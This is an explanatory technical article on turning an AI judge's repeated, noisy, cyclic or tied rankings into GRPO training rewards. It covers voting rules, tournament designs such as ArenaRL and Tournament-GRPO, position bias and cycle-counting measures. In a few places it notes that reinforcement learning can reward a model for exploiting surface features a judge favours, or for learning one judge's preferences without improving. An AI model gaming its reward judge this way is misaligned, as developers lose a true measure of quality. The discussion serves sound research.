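# Turning an AI judge's repeated rankings into rewards when the rankings are noisy, cyclic or tied

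## The problem: many rankings, one reward

A large language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers. In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Where a task has a checkable solution, as in arithmetic or programming, a short program can compute the reward. For tasks without one, such as writing a letter of condolence, developers have relied on people who read two answers and pick the better one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

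Human comparisons are slow and costly, but a second language model can supply them instead. Training on its comparisons is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question containing a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one. They used the probabilities that the model gave to the two options as the training label, which worked much better than recording only the winner. But when the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the probability of its final choice was close to 0 or 1, which hid its uncertainty. The researchers could have recovered that uncertainty only by sampling the reasoning several times, which is one good reason to ask a model the same question repeatedly.

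A *judge* is a language model that compares, ranks or scores responses. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes three formats, in which the judge scores one response, picks the better of two (sometimes with a tie as a third option), or orders a whole set from best to worst. A *ranking* is one ordering of a whole set, produced by one call to the judge. If the judge ranks the same responses ten times, the rankings will often differ. But training needs a single reward for each response, so it requires a rule that turns the ten rankings into rewards. An *aggregation model* is such a rule together with its assumption about why the rankings differ.

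### Why training needs one number per response

The need for a single number comes from the training algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers now use. For each prompt, the model in training writes several responses, and these form a *group*. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 responses per question; *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training with 16. Each response $i$ in a group of $K$ gets a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the reward into an *advantage*:

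$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Training raises the probability of a response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, as *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out, and some implementations leave it out.

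Only reward differences within the group matter, so adding ten points to every reward changes no advantage. If every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often with simple right-or-wrong rewards. Niu and colleagues found that late in training, fewer than 40% of prompts still produced a mix of right and wrong answers.

A judge that scores responses one at a time can cause similar trouble. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores are hard to calibrate for long answers and often bunch together, whereas GRPO relies on information about which response in the group is better. Comparisons provide that information directly, so several teams now have the judge compare the responses in a group with each other.

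The comparisons still have to be turned into one number per response. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, a judge model compares every pair among 16 responses, which makes 120 pairs per prompt, and an aggregated score for each response goes into the formula above. *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares fewer pairs and averages the scores that each response receives. Averaging is itself an aggregation model, and it can pick a different top response from the one that a majority of the judge's rankings would pick.

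GRPO cannot detect a bad choice at this step. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the training methods it surveys rely fully on the reward, even though a reliable reward is impossible to guarantee. It cites a set of mathematical reasoning steps in which about 20% of the labels were wrong, even though trained annotators had labelled them carefully.

### From rankings to a pairwise table

Suppose the judge ranks the same $K$ responses $N$ times. The usual summary is a *pairwise table*, whose entry $n_{ij}$ is the number of rankings that place response $i$ above response $j$. Without ties, $n_{ij} + n_{ji} = N$. A single ranking of 16 responses gives a result for all 120 pairs, but these results are far from independent, because one odd reading of one response can change up to 15 of them.

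The simplest summary of the table is the *win rate*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others in its group:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{n_{ij}}{N}$$

A response's win rate is its Borda score divided by the maximum possible score, $N(K-1)$. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives a candidate $K-1$ points for each first place, $K-2$ for each second place and so on down to zero for last. Average position carries the same information as win rate, because it equals $K - (K-1)w_i$.

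The table of pairwise counts loses some information about the rankings. If a judge returns ABC once (A best, C worst) and CBA once, every pair is tied one to one. BAC and CAB produce the same table, even though A is in the middle both times instead of first once and last once.

### Example 1: a majority favourite against a better average

The judge ranks three responses, A, B and C, ten times. Six of the rankings are ABC and four are BCA. Each cell below shows how many times the judge ranked the row's response above the column's.

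| | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 4 | – | 10 | 0.70 |
| **C** | 4 | 0 | – | 0.20 |

A beats both B and C by 6 to 4. This makes A the Condorcet winner, meaning the candidate that beats every rival head to head, and many people would say it has clearly won. But B has the higher win rate and the better average position, 1.6 against A's 1.8, because A comes last whenever it doesn't come first, while B is never last.

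This difference affects training, even though the judge's answers are the same in both cases. With win rates as rewards, the advantages are about +0.46 for A, +0.93 for B and −1.39 for C, so training reinforces B most. If we instead convert the majority order, A then B then C, into evenly spaced rewards of 1, ½ and 0, which is how Niu and colleagues convert ranks when no answer key exists, the advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then reinforces A strongly and leaves B alone.

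Condorcet's approach counts how many head-to-head contests a candidate wins, while Borda's also counts the margins, so the two can pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate beats each of the others, the closest of them by 11 votes to 10, but loses the Borda count by 38 points to 44. The encyclopedia lists present-day defenders of each approach and describes the debate over which is right as open.

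We have more to go on with a judge than with an electorate, because all ten rankings come from one model and we can ask why they differ. The judge may have a stable preference for A, and the four BCA rankings may be mistakes. If so, the case for A is fairly good. Or A may contain both a brilliant passage and a factual error, and its place may depend on which of them dominates the judge's reasoning in a given call. If so, the four last-place rankings are real evidence of a problem with A, and a rule that ignores how low A was ranked discards that evidence.

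### Example 2: a cycle

In the second set, four rankings are ABC, three are BCA and three are CAB.

| | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 7 | 4 | 0.55 |
| **B** | 3 | – | 7 | 0.50 |
| **C** | 6 | 3 | – | 0.45 |

A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. These results form a *cycle*, also known as intransitivity, as in rock, paper, scissors. No response beats both of the others, so the majority argument that favoured A in Example 1 doesn't apply to any response here.

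Win rates still produce an order, with A on top and C at the bottom, and GRPO can use them as rewards. But training would then make A more likely and C less likely, even though the judge placed C above A in six of the ten rankings. The win rates are also close together, and dividing by their standard deviation stretches the small gaps into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. An order that all ten rankings agreed on would produce the same advantages.

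None of the ten rankings can contain a cycle, because a ranking is transitive by definition. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. With full rankings, a cycle can appear only after pooling, when different sets of rankings form the majority for different pairs. Condorcet found the same paradox in elections, where voters with consistent preferences can produce an inconsistent majority.

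Unlike a full ranking, separate pairwise comparisons can produce a cycle. If a judge compares A with B, B with C and C with A in separate calls, nothing forces its answers to be consistent, even in a single pass through the pairs. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of recent judges on every pair from groups of four responses and found at least one cycle in roughly 5 to 9% of groups. A judge that tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such groups. These judges are therefore far from random, but a training run with many thousands of groups will still encounter cycles constantly. A team that collects only full rankings will never see a cycle inside a single answer, but this isn't evidence that the judge is consistent, because the format rules cycles out.

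### Three assumptions behind any rule

The choice of aggregation model depends on assumptions about the judge's noise, whether cycles are errors, and what a tie means.

Repeating a ranking averages out *random error*, which changes from one repeat to the next, but not *systematic bias*, which recurs in the same direction every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures the random part by repeating the same comparison with the same judge under fixed conditions and recording how stable the verdicts are. A stable judge may still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports two judges in commercial use whose repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly (a reliability above 0.95) but which had a severe position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Ten rankings from such a judge, with the responses always in the same order, give little more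 information than one. Random error also comes in several kinds. If mistakes are more likely between responses of similar quality, it makes sense to fit a *latent score*, an unobserved number for each response that explains the table. If they are more like slips in copying out one correct order, the natural aim is a *consensus order*, a single ranking that represents all the repeats.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that cycles come mainly from random error, and they discard the comparisons that conflict with an estimated overall order. If they are right, the cycle in Example 2 arose by chance from ten noisy calls, and there is a true order. But A might beat B on accuracy, B beat C on clarity and C beat A on tone. Then no single order describes the judge correctly, and a *lottery*, a probability distribution over the responses, may be a more accurate summary.

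Neither example contains a tie, but real judges return them. About 8% of the comparisons in *Voting with the Graph* were ties, and its method treats a tie as no evidence either way. When two responses get equal scores, *Nemotron 3 Nano* breaks the tie with the judge's separate verdict on which is better. A third option is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which treats it as a judgment that the two responses are equally good. The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose A and B tie nine times out of ten and A wins the remaining comparison. Counting ties as half-wins gives A a narrow lead of 5.5 to 4.5, while ignoring them means A wins every comparison that is counted.

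## Collecting the judgments: question format, matchups and repeats

Examples 1 and 2 both start from ten full rankings, but we can also ask a judge for other kinds of judgment. The question format determines how many calls each group needs and whether a cycle can appear in the data.

### Four ways to ask about eight responses

The simplest method is to ask the judge to score each response on its own, which takes 8 calls for a group of 8. Scores are numbers, so they always fall into an order and can't show a cycle, but they are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs tied.

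Another option is to have the judge choose between two responses. Covering every pair among eight responses takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. When Landesberg had the same judge evaluate 7,000 pairs by both methods, ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison. Among the 3,662 pairs with tied scores where the reference labels favoured one response, the judge picked a side in direct comparison 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. So the judge could often detect differences that the scoring scale had hidden.

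Direct comparison has drawbacks beyond the number of calls. Landesberg ran a stricter test with four responses per prompt that also accounted for the tokens used. Comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately, with both judges tested. Comparisons may also be easier to game. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave responses features that the judge favored but that had nothing to do with quality. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding such features, so the weakness matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation.

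Ranking the whole group takes a single call, but it doesn't show how far apart the responses are. The judge also has to read eight responses in one prompt, which is hard when each is a long report. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, tested this format in training. They sampled 8 responses per question from a model that reads images and text, discarded the wrong answers, and had a judge sort the rest into tiers in one call. At least on this task, ranking took fewer judge calls and produced a better model than having the same judge score each response separately. Across five benchmarks, 54.7% of the trained model's answers were correct and had reasoning that supported them, compared with 52.3% for separate scoring and 47.4% with no judge.

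In the last format, the judge picks winners from small subsets, and the winners go on to the next round. With eight responses, a knockout between pairs takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. If the judge keeps the best two from each subset of four and stops when two responses remain, it takes 3 calls. However, responses that drop out in the same round are never compared with each other unless they shared a subset.

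| Format | Calls for 8 responses | What is lost | Can a cycle show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | Small differences, because many scores tie | No |
| Every pair | 28, or 56 in both orders | The rest of the group as context | Yes, in a single pass |
| Ranking of the whole group | 1 | The size of the gaps | Only after pooling several rankings |
| Knockout between pairs | 7 | Order among responses that drop out together | Not within one knockout |
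| Best two from each four | 3 | Order among winners and among losers | Not within one knockout |

A knockout can't show a cycle because a cycle needs three matches among three responses, and the first of the three to lose drops out before all three matches are played.

### What the judge's probabilities add

A stated verdict leaves out how close the decision was. Just before a judge writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers let users read these. For a choice between A and B, we can add up the probability $q(v)$ of all the tokens that express each verdict and take A's share:

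$$p(A) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_A} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_A} q(v) + \sum_{v \in V_B} q(v)}$$

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this formula for yes-or-no verdicts and describes the written verdict as a one-bit reduction of the result. Judges with $p(A) = 0.51$ and $p(A) = 0.99$ will usually both write "A". In principle, one call can therefore supply the proportion we would otherwise estimate from many calls.

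The same idea works for scores. We can average all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that different distributions can share the same most likely score, so the average separates responses that would otherwise tie. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that this soft scoring usually beats reading off a single score.

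When the judge reasons before answering, the method has the same problem that the *Constitutional AI* team encountered. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the verdict token only repeats a decision already made in the written reasoning, so its probability can't show whether another verdict was ever a serious possibility. Sampling the reasoning several times avoids this problem.

We could also tell the judge not to reason. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that this spreads out the probabilities and often improves the results, especially for the weighted average. But some judges don't begin with a verdict, even when the program reads the first token as one. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something else on 12 to 49% of pairs, while two other models did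 so on under 3%. On the affected pairs, the verdict read from the first token mostly followed the order of the two responses. Swapping them changed the result 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing.

Dropping the reasoning can change the verdicts too. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 repeatedly on 500 fixed pairs of answers at temperature zero, which should remove random choice from the output. With the standard instructions, which ask for reasoning, an unchanged rerun still gave a different win, tie or loss on 21.2% of prompts. With versions that asked only for a label, the result changed on 2 to 7%. The default label-only version was more repeatable partly because it called more ties, on 43.5% of prompts compared with 18.5% under the standard instructions. It also dropped instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors,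 so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Another option is to ask the judge to state a probability in words. In Landesberg's data, these stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. For a judge that reasons, a stated probability or several fresh samples seem better than the probability of the final token.

### ArenaRL: five ways to arrange the matches

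Doubling the size of a group roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba looked for arrangements that need fewer comparisons while training models for open-ended tasks such as travel planning.

They first show why they gave up scoring each response separately. As a model improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike, and a judge may score all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. The team scored the responses to an example query many times and compared how much one response's score varied between repeats with how much scores varied across the group in a single pass. The two were similar. Since the spread across the group includes the noise, this suggests that few of the observed differences reflected quality. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns small accidental gaps into full-sized advantages. The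 test used only one query, but *Tournament-GRPO* reports the same bunching of scores.

In ArenaRL, the judge reads two responses together, including the reasoning and tool calls that led to them, and scores both. It then scores them again with the order swapped, so each comparison takes two judge calls. The response with the higher total across both calls wins. ArenaRL tested five ways of arranging the matchups.

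In the round robin, every response meets every other, and its score is its win rate. The team treated this as the gold standard.

With a fixed anchor, the model writes one response, the anchor, by always choosing its most likely next token. The judge compares each of the other seven responses only with this anchor. The scores from these comparisons determine the ranking, and the anchor gets the average of its own seven scores. This takes 7 comparisons, but the judge never compares two responses that both beat the anchor with each other, so their relative order is unreliable.

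Seeded single elimination uses the same 7 anchor comparisons to produce a preliminary ranking. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, with the top two seeds in opposite halves of the bracket. The final order depends on how far each response got, and total scores from all matches separate those eliminated in the same round. The knockout adds 7 comparisons, for a total of 14.

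Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes a response only after its second defeat. This also takes about 14 comparisons.

In the Swiss system, no response is eliminated. Each round pairs responses with the same record so far. Ties in wins are broken by how many matches each response's opponents won. Three rounds of four matches make 12 comparisons, although the paper lists the complexity as $N \log N$.

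All five designs rank the responses and convert the ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the first response to 0 for the last. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each design and compared each trained model's travel plans with those of strong commercial models. The test win rate below is the percentage of untied comparisons that the trained model won.

| Design | Comparisons per group of 8 | Test win rate |
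|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| Fixed anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination nearly matches the round robin with half the judging. The averages support that, but results vary by task. The seeded design scored higher on place searches (69.9 against 66.3) and one-day trips, and clearly lower on route planning (16.9 against 23.3). The test set has 250 queries, so a difference of 0.4 points is about one query. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and I would not read much into the order of designs that are two or three points apart.

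Research on sports tournaments gives another reason for caution. *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) simulated tournaments among 32 players a million times for each of six sets of winning probabilities. The Swiss system was the most accurate for a given number of matches, especially for ranking all the players, and realistic seeding helped only slightly. A wider review, *Tournament design* (2024), describes the evidence on the Swiss system as mixed but reports several studies in which round robins beat knockouts. ArenaRL's seeding may help more than seeding in sport because it adds data from fresh comparisons of the same responses, and the scores from those comparisons also count later as tie-breakers.

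Ranking all eight responses matters here because GRPO uses all eight rewards. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (2016) compared formats for eight players in which the stronger player always wins. Even under that generous assumption, single elimination reliably identified only the winner, while a round robin ranked all eight correctly. In ArenaRL, the four responses that lose in the first round get rewards of 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 0. Their order depends on just two scores per response, one from the comparison with the anchor and one from a knockout match in which each faced a different opponent.

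Group size made a larger difference than the choice of tournament. With seeded single elimination, increasing the group from 8 to 16 responses raised the test win rate from 32.5% to 41.8%. The 16-response tournament takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin among 8, which reached only 32.9%. Generating the extra responses takes more computation, but if judge calls are the bottleneck, this result suggests it is better to judge more responses than to judge fewer more thoroughly.

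The comparison with separate scoring is harder to interpret. Ordinary GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4, no better than before training, but its judge saw only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also saw the steps that led to them. ArenaRL also used more judge calls. Judging 14 pairs in both orders takes 28 calls, enough to score each of 8 responses three or four times and roughly halve the random error in its average score. The gap between the two methods therefore combines the effect of comparison with the effects of more information and more calls.

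### Tournament-GRPO: repeating the tournament

Yang and colleagues, writing in May 2026, four months after ArenaRL, took a different approach to unlucky draws. Instead of seeding one tournament carefully, they run several random ones and add up the results. For a group of 8 and matches between pairs, the reward calculation goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the responses and divide them into four pairs.
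2. Have the judge pick one winner from each pair. Each winner gets one point and advances.
3. Shuffle the winners and repeat until one response remains.
4. Run the whole tournament $M$ times, starting each time with all 8 responses, and add up the points $s_i$.
5. Rescale the totals so that the best response in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

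Here $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A response that follows the required format then gets a separate reward of 1, and GRPO uses the sum of the two rewards.

With $M = 1$, the champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four 0. Half the group gets the same bottom reward, however much those responses differ. Even if the better response wins every match, the second-best has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring 0. Running more tournaments should even out this kind of bad luck.

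The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and scored it on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. They also trained a model on win rates from all 28 pairs. The judge ran at temperature zero, so repeats mostly added new opponents rather than new judgments of the same match.

| | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 | M = 8 | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
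| Judge calls per prompt | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 56 | 28 |
| Score after first epoch | 42.4 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| Score after second epoch | 50.2 | 53.0 | 47.8 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| First epoch, different evaluator | 38.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 43.1 | – | 35.5 |

$M = 3$ is the best setting after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and the worst after two, when it trails both neighbouring settings by at least five points. If repeats simply made the reward more accurate, the scores should rise with $M$ and then level off. Yang and colleagues attribute this pattern to an interaction between the tournament design and the stage of training. That is possible, but chance seems a simpler explanation, because each result comes from a single training run and two runs with identical settings can end up several points apart. Each run took between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU-hours, which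 is probably why the team didn't repeat them.

This affects the main result too. The paper reports a 4.5-point improvement over exhaustive pairwise comparison, but that figure compares the best of ten tournament settings (five values of $M$, with subsets of two or four) with a single pairwise run. After the second epoch, six of the ten settings beat the pairwise run. The ten settings averaged 51.8, just over one point higher than the pairwise run. A method that scored each response separately on several criteria reached 50.7, about the same as the pairwise run.

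The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, also supplied both the training rewards and the scores in the first two rows of results, so a model could score higher by learning what this judge prefers without writing better. The team therefore had another model, Qwen3-30B, evaluate the first-epoch versions. All four tournament settings still beat exhaustive comparison, by 3 to 8 points, which is the best evidence in the paper that the method works, although the best value of $M$ changed from 3 to 4. Three repeated evaluations of each version differed by about a tenth of a point or less, so the evaluator was consistent, but the variation between training runs remains unmeasured.

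ArenaRL has a milder form of the same problem because Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators. People did agree with the automatic evaluations 73.9% of the time. Both papers give reasonable evidence that tournaments that use little compute can train a model, but neither shows whether three repeats are better than two.

### What a knockout assumes

A knockout relies on an assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, there is no need to check A against C. The cycle in Example 2 breaks it. With three responses, two play first and the third waits for the winner. Suppose each match goes to the majority favourite:

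| First match | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

When a judge's preferences among three responses form a cycle, the response that sits out the first match of a knockout tournament always wins. The draw therefore determines the winner, but this can't be detected from a single tournament because the results of its two matches are consistent with a ranking.

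Repeating the tournament with new draws removes the arbitrary winner. If all three draws occur equally often and each win earns a point, A, B and C tie. Their rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt, which seems reasonable when the judge's majority preferences are cyclic. With only one or two tournaments, the model would train on rewards that depend on which draws happened to come up.

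Chance upsets can have a similar effect without a cycle. In Example 1, A beats both rivals by 6 to 4 and B always beats C. If each match gets enough calls to establish the majority, A wins the tournament under every possible draw. If each match gets only one call, and separate calls favour each response in the proportions in the pairwise table, A has to win one or two matches with a 60% chance in each. Averaged over the three draws, A then wins 44% of tournaments, B 48% and C 8%, so the most frequent champion is B, which also has a higher win rate than A.

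If each match is instead the best of three calls, A moves ahead, by 50% to 43%. Adding calls per match therefore reduces noise but also shifts the tournament from close to Borda's answer towards Condorcet's, and a team could make that choice without noticing.

### More pairs or more repeats

Twenty-eight calls can cover every pair among 8 responses once, or 7 pairs four times each. Simulations by Sziklai and colleagues support the wider coverage. Repeating the same matches was a poor use of a limited number of games, and two knockouts with different draws worked better than one with repeated matches. A rematch only refines what we know about a pair that has already been compared. The simulations assume a true order with no cycles or ties, however. When cycles are a concern, there is even more reason to cover every pair, because a cycle can't be detected unless all its pairs are compared.

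The same trade-off exists between judging more prompts and repeating each judgment. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyzes it for a benchmark average. More questions reduce the error from differences between questions. More repeats reduce one part of the judge's noise, but another part depends only on the total number of calls. Training also averages over many prompts, so random errors in separate rewards should partly cancel. Judging more prompts once may therefore be better than judging fewer prompts repeatedly.

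Where repeats are worthwhile, they needn't be equal. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, estimate how much each response's score varies and assign calls in proportion to that variance. If response $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and the total budget is $B$ calls, it should get about

$$n_i \approx B \, \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The variances are unknown at first, so the method starts with a few calls for every response, then uses each new call on the response whose average is least certain. It matched the accuracy of the closest practical alternatives with almost half the calls.

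We can apply the same rule to pairs. If a judge prefers one response with probability $p$, the variance of a single verdict is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for an even split. In Example 1, the variance is 0.24 for A against B and for A against C, and zero for B against C, where all ten rankings agree. After an initial round of calls, nearly all further calls should go to the two matches involving A. Yorke's reruns show a similar pattern, in that 43.4% of tied verdicts changed on a rerun, but only about 5% of those with the widest margins did. However, the rule can waste calls on two responses that are equally good.

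Saha and colleagues assume that the judge's errors average to zero, so their method does not correct systematic bias. Swapping the order of the responses can offset position bias, and changing judges can offset some other biases. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows that rotating through a panel of judges cancels each judge's deviation from the panel's average, which repeating one judge would not do. Rotation does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

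Such shared biases can be large. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs built so that the response that looks better on the surface is actually worse. Even after averaging over both orders, the judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. The judges' internal activations contained better information. A small classifier trained on them with human labels reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Extra repeats wouldn't recover that information, and if a judge prefers the worse response more often than not, they make the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

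## Diagnosing the judge: random error, bias and cycles

Calling the judge more times helps only if its errors average out, so the next step is to find out why its verdicts disagree. Four causes matter most, and repeated calls affect them differently.

### Why a judge disagrees with itself

Random error can cause a cycle. Suppose a judge usually ranks A first, B second and C third, but in one pass it reverses only its verdict on A against C. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With enough repeats, the majority verdict on each pair will match the judge's usual one, and the cycle will disappear.

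The order of presentation can produce the same cycle without any randomness. Suppose a judge can't tell three responses apart and always picks the one listed first. If the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If every prompt lists the responses alphabetically, the same judge returns the consistent order ABC. Repeating the prompts gives the same verdicts in both cases, so detecting the bias requires changing the order of the responses.

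Repeating the rankings also doesn't remove a systematic bias towards a feature such as length, but this kind of bias doesn't cause cycles. A judge that always picks the longer response is ordering responses by length, so its choices are consistent even if they are all wrong. Measures of consistency therefore can't detect the bias. Detecting it requires reference labels or test pairs that differ only in the suspect feature.

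Finally, a judge may apply several criteria and give one verdict. Suppose the correct order is ABC for accuracy, BCA for clarity and CAB for tone, and the judge picks whichever response wins on two of the three. It will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time, without making a mistake. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that a single person who uses several criteria can face this problem, known as Condorcet's paradox. A judge that added up scores with fixed weights would avoid the cycle, because totals can always be put in order. The cycle comes from counting wins, or from weighting the criteria differently in different comparisons.

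| Source of disagreement | Effect of repeating the same prompt | Can it cause a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Averages it out | Yes, mainly with few repeats |
| Order of presentation | None, unless the order changes too | Yes |
| Bias towards a feature such as length | None | No |
| Several criteria in one verdict | None | Yes, if the judge counts wins or shifts the weights |

### Position bias

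The simplest test shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports this test on 1,120 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed its verdict on 25.3% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. These figures mix position bias with random error, which would change some verdicts even without a swap. Random error can be large, since about a fifth of the results changed in Yorke's unchanged reruns. Separating the two therefore requires a rerun in the original order as well as a swap.

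Another measure is how far the win share of the response shown first departs from one half when each pair is shown in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* reports departures from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. The measure removes most of the random error, but opposite biases cancel, so a judge that favours the first response on half its pairs and the second on the other half would score zero.

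The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the first response won most of GPT-4o-mini's repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, the same model chose the second response in 83% of the cases where order affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much stronger bias in that test. Among 908 such cases, it favoured the second response 794 times and the first once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the results worse on another, whereas showing both orders works whichever position the judge favours.

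Many teams then treat a changed verdict as a tie. *Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that this discards information, because the judge may have had a good reason for its choice in one of the orders. Its judges compared a machine learning research proposal with a copy containing a planted flaw. When a judge chose the original in only one of the two orders, another model read the judge's explanation to check whether the judge had found the flaw or guessed. Among the more capable judges, over 86% of these explanations identified the flaw. The figure was 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the most visible position effects in the study.

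Position also matters when a judge ranks a whole group, though the effect can be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) analysed 15,000 rankings of five responses, which were shuffled separately for every call. A response's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on where it appeared, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

Rotating the responses instead of shuffling them can create a cycle, even though each response appears equally often in each position. With three responses, the calls would show ABC, BCA, CAB and then ABC again. A comes before B in two of these three orders, B before C in two, and C before A in two. Over ten calls, a judge that simply copied the order in its prompt would return four ABC, three BCA and three CAB rankings. These are the rankings in Example 2, so its cycle could come from prompt order alone.

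Pairing each order with its reverse removes this problem, because CBA cancels every comparison in ABC. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several ways of choosing the orders. On all seven models tested, designs called terraces left 4.5 to 13.5% less order-related error than rotation and 9.9 to 15.1% less than reversed pairs.

### Counting cycles

Kendall and Smith proposed a standard measure of a judge's consistency in 1940. Suppose the judge compares every pair among $K$ responses, without ties, and response $i$ wins $s_i$ comparisons. A *circular triad* is a set of three responses that form a cycle. The number of circular triads is

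$$T = \binom{K}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all sets of three. In a set without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two, so the second term counts the sets without cycles. The *coefficient of consistency* compares $T$ with its largest possible value:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} K(K^2-1)/24 & K \text{ odd} \\ K(K^2-4)/24 & K \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

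A $\zeta$ of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as the group size allows. If we use the majority result for each pair, Example 1 has $\zeta = 1$ and Example 2 has $\zeta = 0$. Values for different group sizes are hard to compare because a judge that tosses a coin for every pair scores differently in each. On average, a quarter of its triples are cycles, but its average $\zeta$ is 0.5 for groups of four, 0.3 for groups of eight and 0.17 for groups of sixteen.

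The *Cycle Incidence Rate* (CIR), which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Voting with the Graph*, is the share of groups that contain any cycle:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{groups with at least one cycle}}{\text{all groups}}$$

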